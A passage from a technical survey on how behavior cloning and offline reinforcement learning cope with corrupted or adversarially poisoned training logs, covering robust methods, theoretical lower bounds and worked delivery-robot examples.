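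The engineers also have to know ε before they choose b. If they plan for 5% and the true rate is 15%, random errors will touch about 62% of batches of six, and the median batch will probably be corrupted. If they plan for 20% to be safe, they give up averaging altogether. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) has a similar requirement. It learns one weight for each demonstration and tries to push the weights of adversarial ones toward the minimum, but the user must state in advance how many demonstrations to trust.

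### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots in the PyBullet physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Each log had 60,000 state-action pairs from a trained expert. They picked between 0 and 20% of the pairs at random and replaced their actions, either with the extreme values −1 or +1 or with values drawn uniformly between them.

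Plain cloning deteriorated sharply as the corruption rate rose, while Robust Behavior Cloning performed close to the expert at rates up to 20%. In a second test, the rate stayed at 15% while the log size varied from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Even with small logs, the robust method nearly matched plain cloning on clean logs of the same size. It also did better than "Noisy BC", a reweighting method from Sasaki and Yamashina's *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2021).

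These are good results against random faults, and much better than the theorem guarantees. But the false actions were spread evenly across the log, so at least 80% of the relevant records at a typical state were correct. The recorded states remained correct, and the false actions did not consistently point toward one alternative behavior. An attacker with the same budget could have falsified every action in a chosen fifth of the states, and the paper does not test that case. Cloning on clean data also reached expert level with very few samples, which suggests to Liu and colleagues that small errors did not compound much in these tasks.

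### Weighting records by agreement with the rest

Noisy BC needs no estimate of the contamination rate. Sasaki and Yamashina first train a policy on all the data with ordinary behavioral cloning. They then train a new policy, weighting each logged action by the probability the previous policy gave it, and repeat this several times. Actions that disagree with the rest of the data at similar states get low weights, and each round lowers them further. To steady the estimates, they split the data into five parts, train one policy on each and average the five.

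With discrete actions and plentiful data, each round of reweighting multiplies the odds between two actions by their original odds in the log. If 60% of the records at a state show "right" and 40% show "left", the first clone turns right with probability 0.60, the second with 0.69 and the fifth with 0.88. In the limit, the policy always takes the most frequent action, so reweighting doesn't change a clone that already does this. Reweighting is more useful for continuous actions, where it moves the policy from the average of the logged actions toward the region where they are densest.

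The method also amplifies bad records when they are the majority. At the relabeled junction, with 51 left turns and 49 right turns, the fifth clone turns left 55% of the time, and further rounds push that toward 100%. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that the policy fits the wrong behavior if the main peak of the mixed data is closer to that behavior than to the correct one. In their tests, the method did worse when the bad action was always zero than when it was random.

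The method can tolerate a high rate of errors when the errors are scattered. In one experiment, Sasaki and Yamashina pooled demonstrations in which the share of random actions ran from 5% to 100% in steps of five points, so more than half of all actions were random. The method scored 1.06, 1.09 and 1.00 on three simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. The expert's actions cluster together while the random ones spread over the whole permitted range, so the expert's can be the densest group even when they are a minority.

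Averaging five policies accounts for some of the benefit. In an ablation on four robots with 50,000 noisy pairs, the average score across the robots was 0.20 for a single plain clone, 0.44 for five plain clones together, and 0.75 for the full method. The full method reached the expert's level on the ant and the half-cheetah but scored only 0.57 on the hopper and 0.36 on the walker.

Liu and colleagues object that reweighting can compound its own mistakes, because a false record that gets a large weight early on gains more influence in later rounds. An honest record of an unusual situation may have a high loss only because the clone has not yet learned it, and the method will then train the clone to ignore it. Sasaki and Yamashina also assume that mistakes are equally likely in every state. They leave to future work the more realistic case, in which mistakes concentrate at difficult states,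 and deliberate poisoning is a more extreme version of that case.

### What a small trusted set adds

When most of the records at a state are bad and agree with each other, only evidence from outside the log can overrule them, but a small amount can help a lot. An early version of this approach uses confidence scores, which estimate how likely a demonstration is to come from a good policy. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) found that scoring a small portion of the demonstrations significantly improved imitation. In the experiment with pooled demonstrations, one of their methods, 2IWIL, also matched the expert, scoring between 1.02 and 1.22. It used confidence labels and practice in the simulator, whereas Noisy BC had neither, so labels add little when errors are scattered randomly.

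A few complete runs by a known expert can replace the scores. In *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) first analyze the case where an engineer simply adds a large log of uncertain quality to the expert's runs and clones everything. They prove that the loss is at most of the same order as the linear loss for complete bad runs in the previous section, plus a term that vanishes as the log grows. They also prove that some tasks incur a loss of this size.

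Li and colleagues also prove that bad actions at states the expert never visits don't worsen the bound, which already allows for the clone losing everything once it leaves the expert's states. An attacker can still make the actual loss approach that worst case, as in the earlier example, where a few corrupted records beyond the fire door turned a recoverable mistake into a permanent one.

The proposed remedy, WBCU (called ISW-BC in a later version), weights each record by how common it is in the expert's runs relative to the combined data. It estimates this ratio by training a discriminator, a classifier that separates the expert's records from the combined ones. If the discriminator outputs c for a record, the weight is c/(1 − c).

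Suppose the delivery company adds five verified runs, all turning right at the junction, to the poisoned log with 51 left turns and 49 right turns. Right turns make up 100% of the trusted records at the junction and 54 of the 105 combined records, so each right turn gets a weight of 105/54, or about 1.9. Left turns never occur in the trusted runs, so they get a weight of zero, and the policy learns to turn right even though the poisoned log has more left turns.

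However, the trusted runs take precedence over the large log because everything in the log that does not appear in them is discarded. Li and colleagues prove that if the discriminator treats every state-action pair separately, the result is identical to cloning the trusted runs alone. For the log to help, the discriminator must generalize, giving high weight to good records because they resemble trusted ones. Their theorem showing that the log can help assumes that a linear rule on the features can separate good records from bad ones with a sufficient margin.

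An attacker would try to break that assumption. If one run in ten passes the fire door, five trusted runs all miss it with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. The discriminator then has to classify a left turn at the fire door based on turns elsewhere, and it may accept a poisoned record that looks like a proper turn at another door. A trusted set protects the states it covers, but protection elsewhere depends on how well the discriminator generalizes. The most useful trusted runs would therefore be those that pass through rare but critical states.

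Li and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots, using one expert trajectory per robot and one of two kinds of additional data. The first was the full training history of another agent, which contained many expert-level runs. The second mixed clean expert runs with copies that had noise in their actions. With the first kind, cloning all the data worked better than cloning the expert trajectory alone, but with the second it worked worse. Only their weighted method performed well with both, and it depended on a penalty that kept the discriminator smooth. Neither dataset contained records designed to make a discriminator misclassify them.

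### When most of the data is bad

LEOS-IL, the method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), needs even less trusted information, but it uses the identity of each contributor. It assumes that every contributor mixes good and bad records in unknown proportions. If two contributors supply equally large datasets, one with 15% good records and the other with 5%, the first supplies three quarters of all the good records but only 47% of the bad ones. A classifier trained to guess who supplied a record will therefore sort the good from the bad without quality labels.

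This reveals two groups but not which one is good, so the estimates can come out inverted, with every expert record marked as bad. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five state-action pairs, though they found that checking just one works about as well. The policy then trains in the simulator, using the estimated quality of its actions as a reward, while the method keeps refining its estimates.

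They tested it on six contributors whose records were 5% to 15% good, averaging 10%. The bad records came from an earlier, less skilled version of the expert policy. The table gives the resulting returns. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations, serves as a reference because it received only the good records. RIL is the method from *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2021). Pan and colleagues say this method relies on most of the data being good.

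| Robot | Plain cloning | RIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL on good records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,754 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 45 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 437 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

A policy can come close to expert performance when 90% of its data is poor, far beyond the limit of one half, because the contributors' identities, the expert's answers and practice in the simulator all add information that the state-action records lack.

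Before the practice, only 43% to 79% of the records that the method marked as good were actually good. The practice raised that share to between 88% and almost 100%. However, Pan and colleagues set the number of records the method should treat as good to match the true share, which a real user might not know.

The success does not carry over to an attack. LEOS-IL assumes that all bad records come from one shared suboptimal policy, but an attacker can contribute a behavior that nobody else shows or spread poisoned runs over several accounts. One expert answer is enough to identify which of two groups is good across the whole dataset, but it doesn't show which action is right at the junction, where an attacker may have falsified a few turns in otherwise excellent runs.

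### Selecting demonstrations by how the policy performs

Other methods get their outside evidence by running the learned policy. They mainly address a subtler kind of low quality, in which every demonstration succeeds but some use techniques that a robot can't reliably copy. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) give the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. People can do this, but a robot tends to drop the spoon.

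Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it at several stages of its training and record which attempts, called rollouts, succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from the robot's state whether a rollout will succeed, and check it on rollouts from a different stage.
4. Apply the classifier to the original demonstrations, drop those with a below-average score, and train again.

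Chen and colleagues mixed human and scripted demonstrations in six proportions for a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg. Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. The rate reached 96.5% with 200 human demonstrations and 400 scripted ones, so Demo-SCORE does not need the better technique to be the more common one. With only ten rollouts from each training stage, the average was still 92.0%. On four tasks with real robot arms, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points.

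*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of each demonstration more directly, using influence functions. These approximate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For each action in a rollout, the method estimates how much a demonstration raised that action's probability. It adds up these effects over the rollout, multiplies the total by +1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed, and averages the results over all rollouts. A demonstration that mostly encouraged the actions in failed rollouts gets a low score, and the user chooses how many of the lowest-scoring demonstrations to remove.

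One of their experiments resembles a log in which most demonstrations are bad. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, and two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin while one third picked it up. Before testing, Agia and colleagues changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Selecting demonstrations based on 25 rollouts raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. Demo-SCORE could not run because its classifier needs examples of success. Methods that prefer consistent demonstrations also did badly, because the sliding motions were more consistent.

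In a second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the background color in the demonstrations correlated with the pulling technique. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing demonstrations that reinforced this correlation. Selecting data also improved π0, a general-purpose robot model with extensive earlier training, so that earlier training alone had not taught the model to ignore poor demonstrations.

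Neither group tested deliberate poisoning. Rollouts should expose an attack that makes the robot fail often, even if most of the data is bad, because they measure success in the real world rather than from the log. They are much less likely to expose an attack on a rare state. If the robot reaches the poisoned state in 1% of runs, 25 rollouts have a 78% chance of missing it, and 100 rollouts have a 37% chance. An attack that changes the robot's route without causing a failure doesn't affect the success score, and ordinary rollouts will not activate a backdoor.

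Removing demonstrations can also make the policy worse. Dropping almost any demonstration did so in one of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, though in another task 15% of the data was enough for the best result. Chen and colleagues warn that their filter can narrow the range of states covered by the training data. This could help an attacker. Suppose ten honest demonstrations and nine poisoned ones pass the fire door. If the filter drops two of the honest ones for clumsy driving elsewhere in the run, the poisoned demonstrations outnumber the honest ones at the door, nine to eight.

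## The damage no offline reinforcement learning method can prevent

Unlike the imitation methods in the previous section, offline RL uses a record of how each action turned out, so it can reject a common but bad action without a trusted set. But an attacker can falsify outcomes too, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully prevent the resulting loss, however large the log. They also prove that when the log covers some actions poorly, no algorithm can both do well on clean data and withstand an unknown amount of corruption.

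### Linear Markov decision processes

The first theorem concerns linear Markov decision processes. In this model, a function φ describes each state-action pair (s, a) by d numbers, called features, where d is the dimension of the problem. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the probability of moving to state s′ is another weighted sum, φ(s, a)·μ(s′). The learner is given φ but has to estimate the weights θ and μ from the log.

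In the tabular case, each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With S states and A actions, d is then SA, so a robot with 50 states and 4 actions has d = 200. A record of one pair gives the learner no information about any other. If the rewards and transitions depended on only a few shared features, d would be much smaller and each record would help the learner estimate many pairs.

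### Two worlds, one log

According to the theorem, every algorithm falls short of the best policy by at least order dHε in the worst case, where H is the horizon and ε is a fraction of transitions. The proof constructs two worlds that require different behavior but can produce the same log.

Suppose the robot now earns a reward of 1 whenever someone hands it a parcel while it waits at a counter. Its log has 100,000 transitions over 200 state-action pairs. The average pair has 500 transitions, so the rarest has at most 500, or 0.5% of the log. Let waiting at the basement counter be the rarest pair, with exactly 500 transitions. The robot could be in either of two worlds. In both, it receives a parcel on 10% of the steps it spends waiting at the lobby counter. At the basement counter, it never receives one in the first world and receives one on 20% of steps in the second.

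In the second world, about 100 of the 500 basement records have a reward of 1. An adversary who can alter 100 transitions, or 0.1% of the log, changes all of these to 0. The result looks like an honest log from the first world, so a learner has to behave the same way in both. If the robot has 15 steps left when it reaches a counter, it loses the following number of parcels per run, compared with the best policy for each world:

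| Where the robot waits | Loss if the basement never pays | Loss if the basement pays on 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the lobby | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always in the basement | 1.5 | 0 |
| Half of the time in each | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Whatever the robot does, it loses at least 0.75 parcels per run in one of the two worlds. A better algorithm can't reduce this, because nothing in the log distinguishes the worlds.

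The general proof has the same steps:

1. The shares of the SA pairs add up to 1, so at least one pair has a share of at most 1/(SA).
2. One world gives this pair a reward of 1 with probability SAε, and the other gives it no reward. In both worlds, a second pair pays with probability SAε/2.
3. In the first of these worlds, the rare pair earns about SAε × N/(SA) = εN rewards in a log of N transitions. The adversary can erase exactly that many.
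4. The learner can't tell the worlds apart, so in one of them it loses at least SAε/4 at every step it spends collecting rewards. With a number of such steps proportional to H, the total is of order SAHε, which is dHε.

The number of rewards at the rare pair varies by chance and can exceed the adversary's budget, but Zhang and colleagues show that the erasure succeeds with probability at least 1/4, which is enough for the theorem. They make the loss grow with the horizon by arranging the states in a branching tree, so that a policy can reach any state in about half the horizon and then repeat one action there. The reward repeats only if the rare pair's action leads back to the same state. At least half the pairs in the tree meet this condition, so requiring it changes the bound only by a constant factor.

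The more pairs there are, the less corruption it takes to rewrite all the evidence about one of them. For a log of 100,000 transitions, the numbers are:

| State-action pairs | Most records the rarest pair can have | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 200 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0.005% |

These are the most favorable figures for the learner, because they are for a log that records every pair equally often. In most real logs, the rarest pairs have much smaller shares. The theorem holds even if the learner can choose how often to record each pair, as long as it chooses before it knows the rewards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε. At a contamination rate of 1%, that is only 100 pairs.

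The adversary in this proof changes only the rewards. Every recorded position, action and next position is authentic, so engineers who checked the log against a map of the building would find nothing wrong. The adversary also doesn't need to see the log in advance, only to know how often each pair tends to occur. A broken parcel scanner at the basement counter could produce the same false records.

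### Why an optimizer is more exposed than a clone

In the earlier calculation for behavior cloning, the average contamination over the expert's states was at most about 2ε, regardless of the number of states. The rarest pair adds little to that average because the expert seldom visits it.

An optimizer chooses actions by their logged rewards, even if the expert rarely took them. Suppose the basement never has a parcel, and an attacker changes 100 of its 500 rewards from 0 to 1. Waiting there now appears to earn a reward on 20% of steps, twice as often as in the lobby. An optimizer that treats the log as accurate will wait in the basement for 15 of its 20 steps, or 75% of the time. Waiting there makes up only 0.5% of the log, so the optimizer does it 150 times as often as the expert did. A clone would ignore the rewards and wait there about as often as the expert.

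The clone is safer partly because its loss is measured against the expert, which is a lower standard than the best possible policy used in the theorem. If the basement really does give a reward on 20% of steps and the expert rarely goes there, the clone misses most of that reward. By the theorem's standard, cloning does no better than any other algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the dimension d also matters in imitation learning. The calculation for cloning suggests that it need not matter when there are finitely many states and unlimited data. A clone that samples its actions departs from the expert's choices in at most about a 2εH fraction of its runs. Each of those runs loses at most H in reward, so the clone's total loss against the expert is at most about 2εH². This bound grows faster with the horizon than dHε does, but it does not depend on the number of state-action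 pairs.

The dimension factor also sets offline RL apart from classical robust statistics. When a statistician estimates the averages of 200 quantities, each record typically contains all 200. Corrupting 0.1% of the records then corrupts 0.1% of the evidence about each quantity, and a good estimator's error doesn't grow with the number of quantities. In tabular RL, each transition contains evidence about only one state-action pair. The learner in effect estimates 200 separate averages from one pool of data, and the adversary can choose which to attack. Zhang and colleagues call this a multi-task effect, in which an overall contamination rate of ε becomes about dε at the chosen pair.

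If the pairs share structure, the effective dimension can be much smaller. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study problems with d features of which only s affect the rewards and transitions. Their best guarantee has a corruption term of order H³√(sκε), where ε is now a fraction of trajectories and κ measures how well the log covers the best policy. A robot with 20,000 features but only ten relevant ones may therefore be less exposed than the table above implies. However, the algorithm with this guarantee needs a lot of computation, because it must search for the relevant features in corrupted data.

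The dimension factor remains when there are two players. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound of the same order, dHε, for learning an equilibrium between two opponents from a corrupted log.

### What happens when the adversary can't choose the records

A newer lower bound covers an adversary who can't concentrate the corruption. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study Q-learning, which updates its value estimates as each transition arrives. At each step, independently with probability ε < 1/2, the adversary may replace the reward with any number. The adversary can't choose which steps these are, so about the same fraction of rewards is false at every state-action pair.

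If the true rewards have no randomness, random corruption does much less damage than targeted corruption. If 40% of all rewards are falsified at random, about 200 of the 500 basement records are corrupted, and the median still gives the exact reward. An adversary who chooses which records to corrupt can make that median wrong by altering 251 of them, or about 0.25% of the log.

Random rewards make some error unavoidable even against the weaker adversary. Suppose the rewards are known only to have a standard deviation of at most 1, and ε is 1%. In one world, the true reward is always 0, and the adversary inserts a 10 whenever the coin flip lets it corrupt a step. In another, the true reward is 10 on 1% of steps and 0 otherwise, and the adversary inserts rewards with the same frequencies. The learner's data is 1% tens and 99% zeros in both worlds, but the true average reward is 0 in the first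 and 0.1 in the second. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the long-run values are 0 and 10.

For rewards with standard deviation σ, Maity and Mitra prove that an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) in the value estimates is unavoidable. This error depends more strongly on ε than dHε does, since √ε is 10% when ε is 1%. The square root arises because very large rewards can be rare and still authentic. But the theorem concerns only the accuracy of the values, and errors in them do not harm the policy if they leave the ranking of the actions unchanged.

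### Limits on the total size of the corruption

Ye and colleagues adapt the argument of Zhang and colleagues to cumulative corruption, ζ, which is the total size of the distortions. They prove that even a learner that knows ζ cannot avoid a suboptimality of order dζ/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Substituting ε = ζ/(nH) turns dHε into dζ/n, but the two results use different reward scales. Zhang and colleagues allow an expected reward of up to 1 at every step, while Ye and colleagues allow a total of at most 1 for the whole run.

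For 5,000 runs, 200 pairs and a total distortion of 5, dζ/n is 0.2, or a fifth of the highest possible return (ignoring the unspecified constant). It reaches 1 when ζ is 25. The average pair has 5,000/200 = 25 records at any one step of the run, so here too the critical amount is what it takes to rewrite the evidence about one pair.

The same formula shows when a larger log helps. If the total distortion stays at 5 while the log grows to 50,000 runs, the unavoidable loss falls to a tenth. But if a fixed percentage of all new data is corrupted, ζ grows in proportion to n and the loss does not shrink. dζ/n assumes the best possible coverage. The general bound is inversely proportional to the log's coverage in its least-covered direction.

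Protecting the rewards is not enough to prevent this damage. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that already knows every reward and uses the log only to model where actions lead. The adversary changes the probabilities of the next states but can't make an impossible next state possible. The size of a change is the largest relative change in any of these probabilities, and C limits the sum of these sizes over T trajectories.

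For linear problems under uniform coverage, the loss has a proven lower bound of order dC/T. An adversary can therefore cause unavoidable loss by falsifying either the logged reward for an action or the logged state that followed it.

### When the contamination rate is unknown

The losses described so far occur even if the learner is given the maximum share of the log that may be corrupt. Without that limit, there is a further problem, which Zhang and colleagues demonstrate with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two actions.

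Suppose the robot chooses between an old and a new corridor once per run, and earns 1 if the parcel arrives on time. The log has 10,000 runs. The robot took the old corridor in 9,500 of them and was on time in half. It took the new corridor in the other 500 and was on time in 350, or 70%. Two explanations fit these numbers equally well:

- The log is clean, and the new corridor works 70% of the time.
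- The new corridor works only 30% of the time, and an adversary changed 200 of its 350 failures into successes. These 200 records are 2% of the log.

A learner that performs well on clean data has to choose the new corridor, because under the first explanation the old one yields 0.2 fewer deliveries per run. But under the second explanation, the new corridor is the one that yields 0.2 fewer. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way doesn't help, because the adversary's share stays at 2%. Testing the policy on a held-out part of the log doesn't help either, because that part contains the same forged successes.

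If the engineers know that up to 2% of the log may be false, they have a reason to choose the old corridor, because the same 200 forgeries could have changed its logged success rate by only about 2 percentage points. They still lose 0.2 if the log was clean, so knowing ε doesn't remove the risk. But they need ε to decide how much to distrust a promising action with few records.

The loss doesn't have to shrink with the contamination rate. Suppose the new corridor appears in only 10 of the 10,000 runs and never works. Forging successes in those 10 runs, 0.1% of the log, makes it look perfect, and a learner that relies on them loses half a delivery per run compared with the old corridor. Zhang and colleagues show that if an algorithm's loss on clean data goes to zero as the log grows, then for any ε up to 1/2 there is a problem in which, with probability at least 1/4, corruption makes it lose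 at least 1/2. Nika and colleagues note that the same impossibility result holds in two-player games.

The theorem does not apply if every action is guaranteed a fixed share of the data. With uniform coverage, an algorithm can work without being given ε, provided that its regression method can too. Its loss is then proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures coverage in the least covered direction. In the tabular case, ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. In the corridor example, with ε at 2% and ξ at 5%, the loss of 0.2 is still possible, but it now has to shrink as ε falls.

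Even this guarantee is useful only when ε is smaller than ξ. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which infers rewards from human preferences, also has an error term proportional to ε/ξ, and its theorem requires the coverage measure ξ to be at least 5ε. Since ξ can't exceed 1/d when the d-dimensional features have length at most 1, a problem with 200 dimensions could meet that requirement only if the contamination rate ε is at most 0.1%.

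### What a learner gains by collecting its own data

A learner that can still act can resolve the corridor problem by taking each corridor equally often. In 10,000 new runs, it would take the new corridor 5,000 times. If that corridor's true success rate is 30%, about 1,500 of those runs succeed. An adversary who forges another 200 successes raises the apparent rate only to 34%, well below the old corridor's 50%. The contamination rate is 2% in both cases, but the forgeries now make up 4% of the new corridor's records instead of 40%. The adversary relied on the log containing few runs through the new corridor, and exploration adds many more.

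Zhang and colleagues therefore describe robust offline RL as strictly harder than robust online RL. They cite an online method that finds a policy with a loss of order √(κε) without knowing ε, although it needs a policy that already explores well. They also note that the best lower bound then known for online learning was of order Hε, with no dimension factor.

Later results narrow this gap when the adversary can see what the learner does. Ye, He and colleagues prove that such an adversary can force an online learner to lose at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 in total, given enough episodes. The average loss over T episodes is then of order dHC/T, so the dimension factor d appears online too.

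Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the damage depends on whether the adversary acts before or after the learner chooses. They study repeated single decisions with d features and measure the total reward lost. If the adversary distorts the reward after seeing the chosen action, and only that distortion counts toward its total C, the unavoidable loss from corruption is of order dC. If it must commit to a level of distortion before the choice, the loss falls to order √d times that total, a tenfold difference with 100 features.

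An adversary who sees each action before choosing its corruption can wait until the learner tries the action it wants to discredit, and use its whole budget on those trials. This is the rarest-pair attack, carried out as the data arrives. An adversary who must commit in advance wastes much of its budget on rounds in which the learner does something else. The learner gets this protection only if it chooses actions at random. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that deterministic algorithms get no protection, because the adversary can predict their next action.

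An unknown contamination level can also be a problem for online learners. The method of Ye, He and colleagues needs a tolerance set in advance, and if the actual corruption exceeds it, the total loss may grow in proportion to the number of episodes. *CRIMED* (2023) considers bandits in which each reward is false with a fixed probability and a false reward can take any value. Without a known upper limit on that probability, no method can reliably identify the best action, even with unlimited trials. This is compatible with the online guarantee that Zhang and colleagues cite, because that guarantee allows a loss that grows with ε and so doesn't require identifying the best action.

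Many engineers would start from an existing log and then let the robot practice. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) proves a related impossibility result for this approach. It constructs two problems whose logs have the same distribution but whose best actions differ, so the log helps in one and misleads in the other. Without outside information about the possible bias, no method can both benefit from the log in the first problem and do as well in the second as a standard method that ignores the log.

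## Offline reinforcement learning algorithms with proven corruption bounds

In the worst case, every offline RL algorithm suffers a loss of at least order dHε, but several have proven upper bounds on their loss. The gap between these bounds and the unavoidable loss depends on how well the log covers the relevant states and actions. Most of the algorithms also require an estimate of the amount of corruption as an input.

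### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues adapt a standard method that estimates Q by working backward from the end of a run. Their version, robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), has five steps:

1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step of a run.
2. For the last step, fit a linear rule that predicts the logged reward from the features.
3. Move back one step and fit again. Each record's target is now its reward plus the estimated value of its next state.
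4. Optionally subtract a penalty, the pessimism bonus Γ(s, a), from each estimate. Clip the result to the possible range, from 0 to the number of steps left.
5. After working back to the first step, use the policy that takes the highest-valued action at each step.

R-LSVI limits the effect of corrupted data by fitting with a robust regression method instead of ordinary least squares. Zhang and colleagues treat this method as an interchangeable component, or oracle. In the tabular case, the oracle only has to compute a robust average for each state-action pair. When pairs share features, one false record can affect many estimates, which makes robust regression harder.

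### What a robust regression oracle does

One approach is to remove the records that pull hardest on the fit. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) starts with an ordinary fit and computes each record's gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction the record pulls on the fitted parameters. A few outliers can hold the fit away from the uncorrupted records only if their gradients are large and point the same way. Sever therefore finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each record by the square of its gradient's component in that direction. It removes some of the highest-scoring records, refits, and repeats.

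The earlier speed example, with 99 honest records at one meter free and one false record of a standstill at 100 meters free, shows why SEVER uses gradients instead of errors to filter records. Least squares gives a ratio of speed to distance of about 0.10 instead of 10. The error is 9.90 for each honest record and 9.80 for the false one, so a filter that drops the largest errors would start with honest records. The gradient is the error times the distance, which is about 10 for an honest record and 980 for the false one. Once SEVER removes the false record, the ratio returns to 10.

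Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER, which removes outliers from training data, on a spam filter with planted training messages. With 1% of messages planted, the spam filter's error rate was at most 7.3% across their attacks, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler outlier-removal methods and 3% on clean data. At 3%, six of 48 attacks raised the error much more, to as much as 13.5%, because some outliers had no effect until SEVER had removed others. A third round of outlier removal reduced the error on those six to at most 7.4%.

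Other oracles trim the data. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) starts from the idea of searching for a linear rule together with the large subset of records that it fits best. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) first removes records with suspicious inputs, then applies a classical method that limits the influence of large errors. The method's error from corruption is of order ε^(3/4) if the features have bounded fourth moments and a known covariance, and almost proportional to ε if the features are normally distributed. *Robust Linear Regression* proves that the ε^(3/4) rate is the best possible under its assumptions.

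The fast oracle of Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time*, runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the data, but with a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is 10¹² when the contamination rate ε is 1%. A more basic limit concerns the condition number, the ratio between the features' largest and smallest variance in any direction. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) point out in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* that the known fast methods that need only about d records work only if ε times the condition number is small. At a condition number of 100, ε must be roughly 1% or less.

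Polynomial-time methods avoid this limit when they have about d² records. For normally distributed features, Adil and colleagues give evidence that efficient methods may be unable to avoid it with far fewer records. A log that rarely records some actions can easily have a high condition number, so the best oracles may be impractical for the logs where they are needed.

### Full coverage

Zhang and colleagues assume an oracle with two guarantees rather than constructing one, so their theorems hold only if such an oracle exists for the given log. Klivans and colleagues prove that robust regression is impossible without some assumption about the distribution of the features.

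The first guarantee applies when the log covers every direction of the feature space to at least a degree ξ. The oracle's error in the fitted weights is then at most of order γε/ξ, where γ is the noise in the targets, plus a term that vanishes as the log grows. In this case R-LSVI needs no bonus. If the noise in the rewards is bounded, its loss is at most of order

H³ε/ξ

plus a vanishing term. One factor of H comes from the targets, which contain future values as large as H. Another comes from errors adding up over the H steps, and the third is the cost of splitting the log. Zhang and colleagues split it to simplify the proof and say that practical versions don't need to.

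This is the guarantee from the previous section that doesn't require knowing ε, unless the oracle needs it. It fails once ε exceeds ξ because an adversary could then corrupt all the data in the least-covered direction.

With the best possible coverage, ξ is 1/d and the bound becomes dH³ε, which is H² times the unavoidable loss dHε. For a 20-step task with 200 equally covered state-action pairs, and ignoring constants, the upper bound falls below the maximum return of 20 only if fewer than one record in 80,000 is false. The lower bound reaches 20 only when one record in 200 is false. Between these rates, the bounds do not establish whether R-LSVI would work.

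### Partial coverage

Most logs lack full coverage. The oracle's second guarantee needs no coverage assumption, but it is weaker. It bounds the average squared prediction error over the log to order γ²ε, plus a vanishing term.

In the tabular case, suppose one state-action pair makes up a fraction ν of the log. If the average squared error over the whole log is ε and all of it falls on this pair, the pair's own average squared error is ε/ν, so its estimate can be off by √(ε/ν). Because targets can be as large as H, the pessimism bonus for the pair is H√(ε/ν), ignoring constants and vanishing terms.

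Subtracting the bonus protects against actions that look good because of a few false records. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss against a comparison policy is at most twice the total bonus that policy would collect over a run. Let κ be the relative condition number, which in the tabular case is the coverage ratio from the service lift example. For bounded noise, the corruption part of the loss is at most of order

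H²d√(κε).

The comparison policy can be any policy that the log covers, so R-LSVI does nearly as well as the best covered policy if the bound is small. But the bound is very loose. Even when κ is 1, its best possible value, the bound for the same 20-step task with 200 pairs falls below the maximum return only if fewer than one record in 16 million is false.

### Setting the contamination rate too low or too high

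The bonus contains ε, so the engineers have to supply a value for it. In the corridor example's log, the old corridor succeeded in 50% of 9,500 runs and the new one in 70% of 500. The table shows the estimates after subtracting √(ε/ν), with H equal to 1 because there is only one decision.

| Assumed ε | Old corridor | New corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | New |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.56 | New |
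| 1% | 0.40 | 0.25 | Old |
| 2% | 0.35 | 0.07 | Old |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | Tie |

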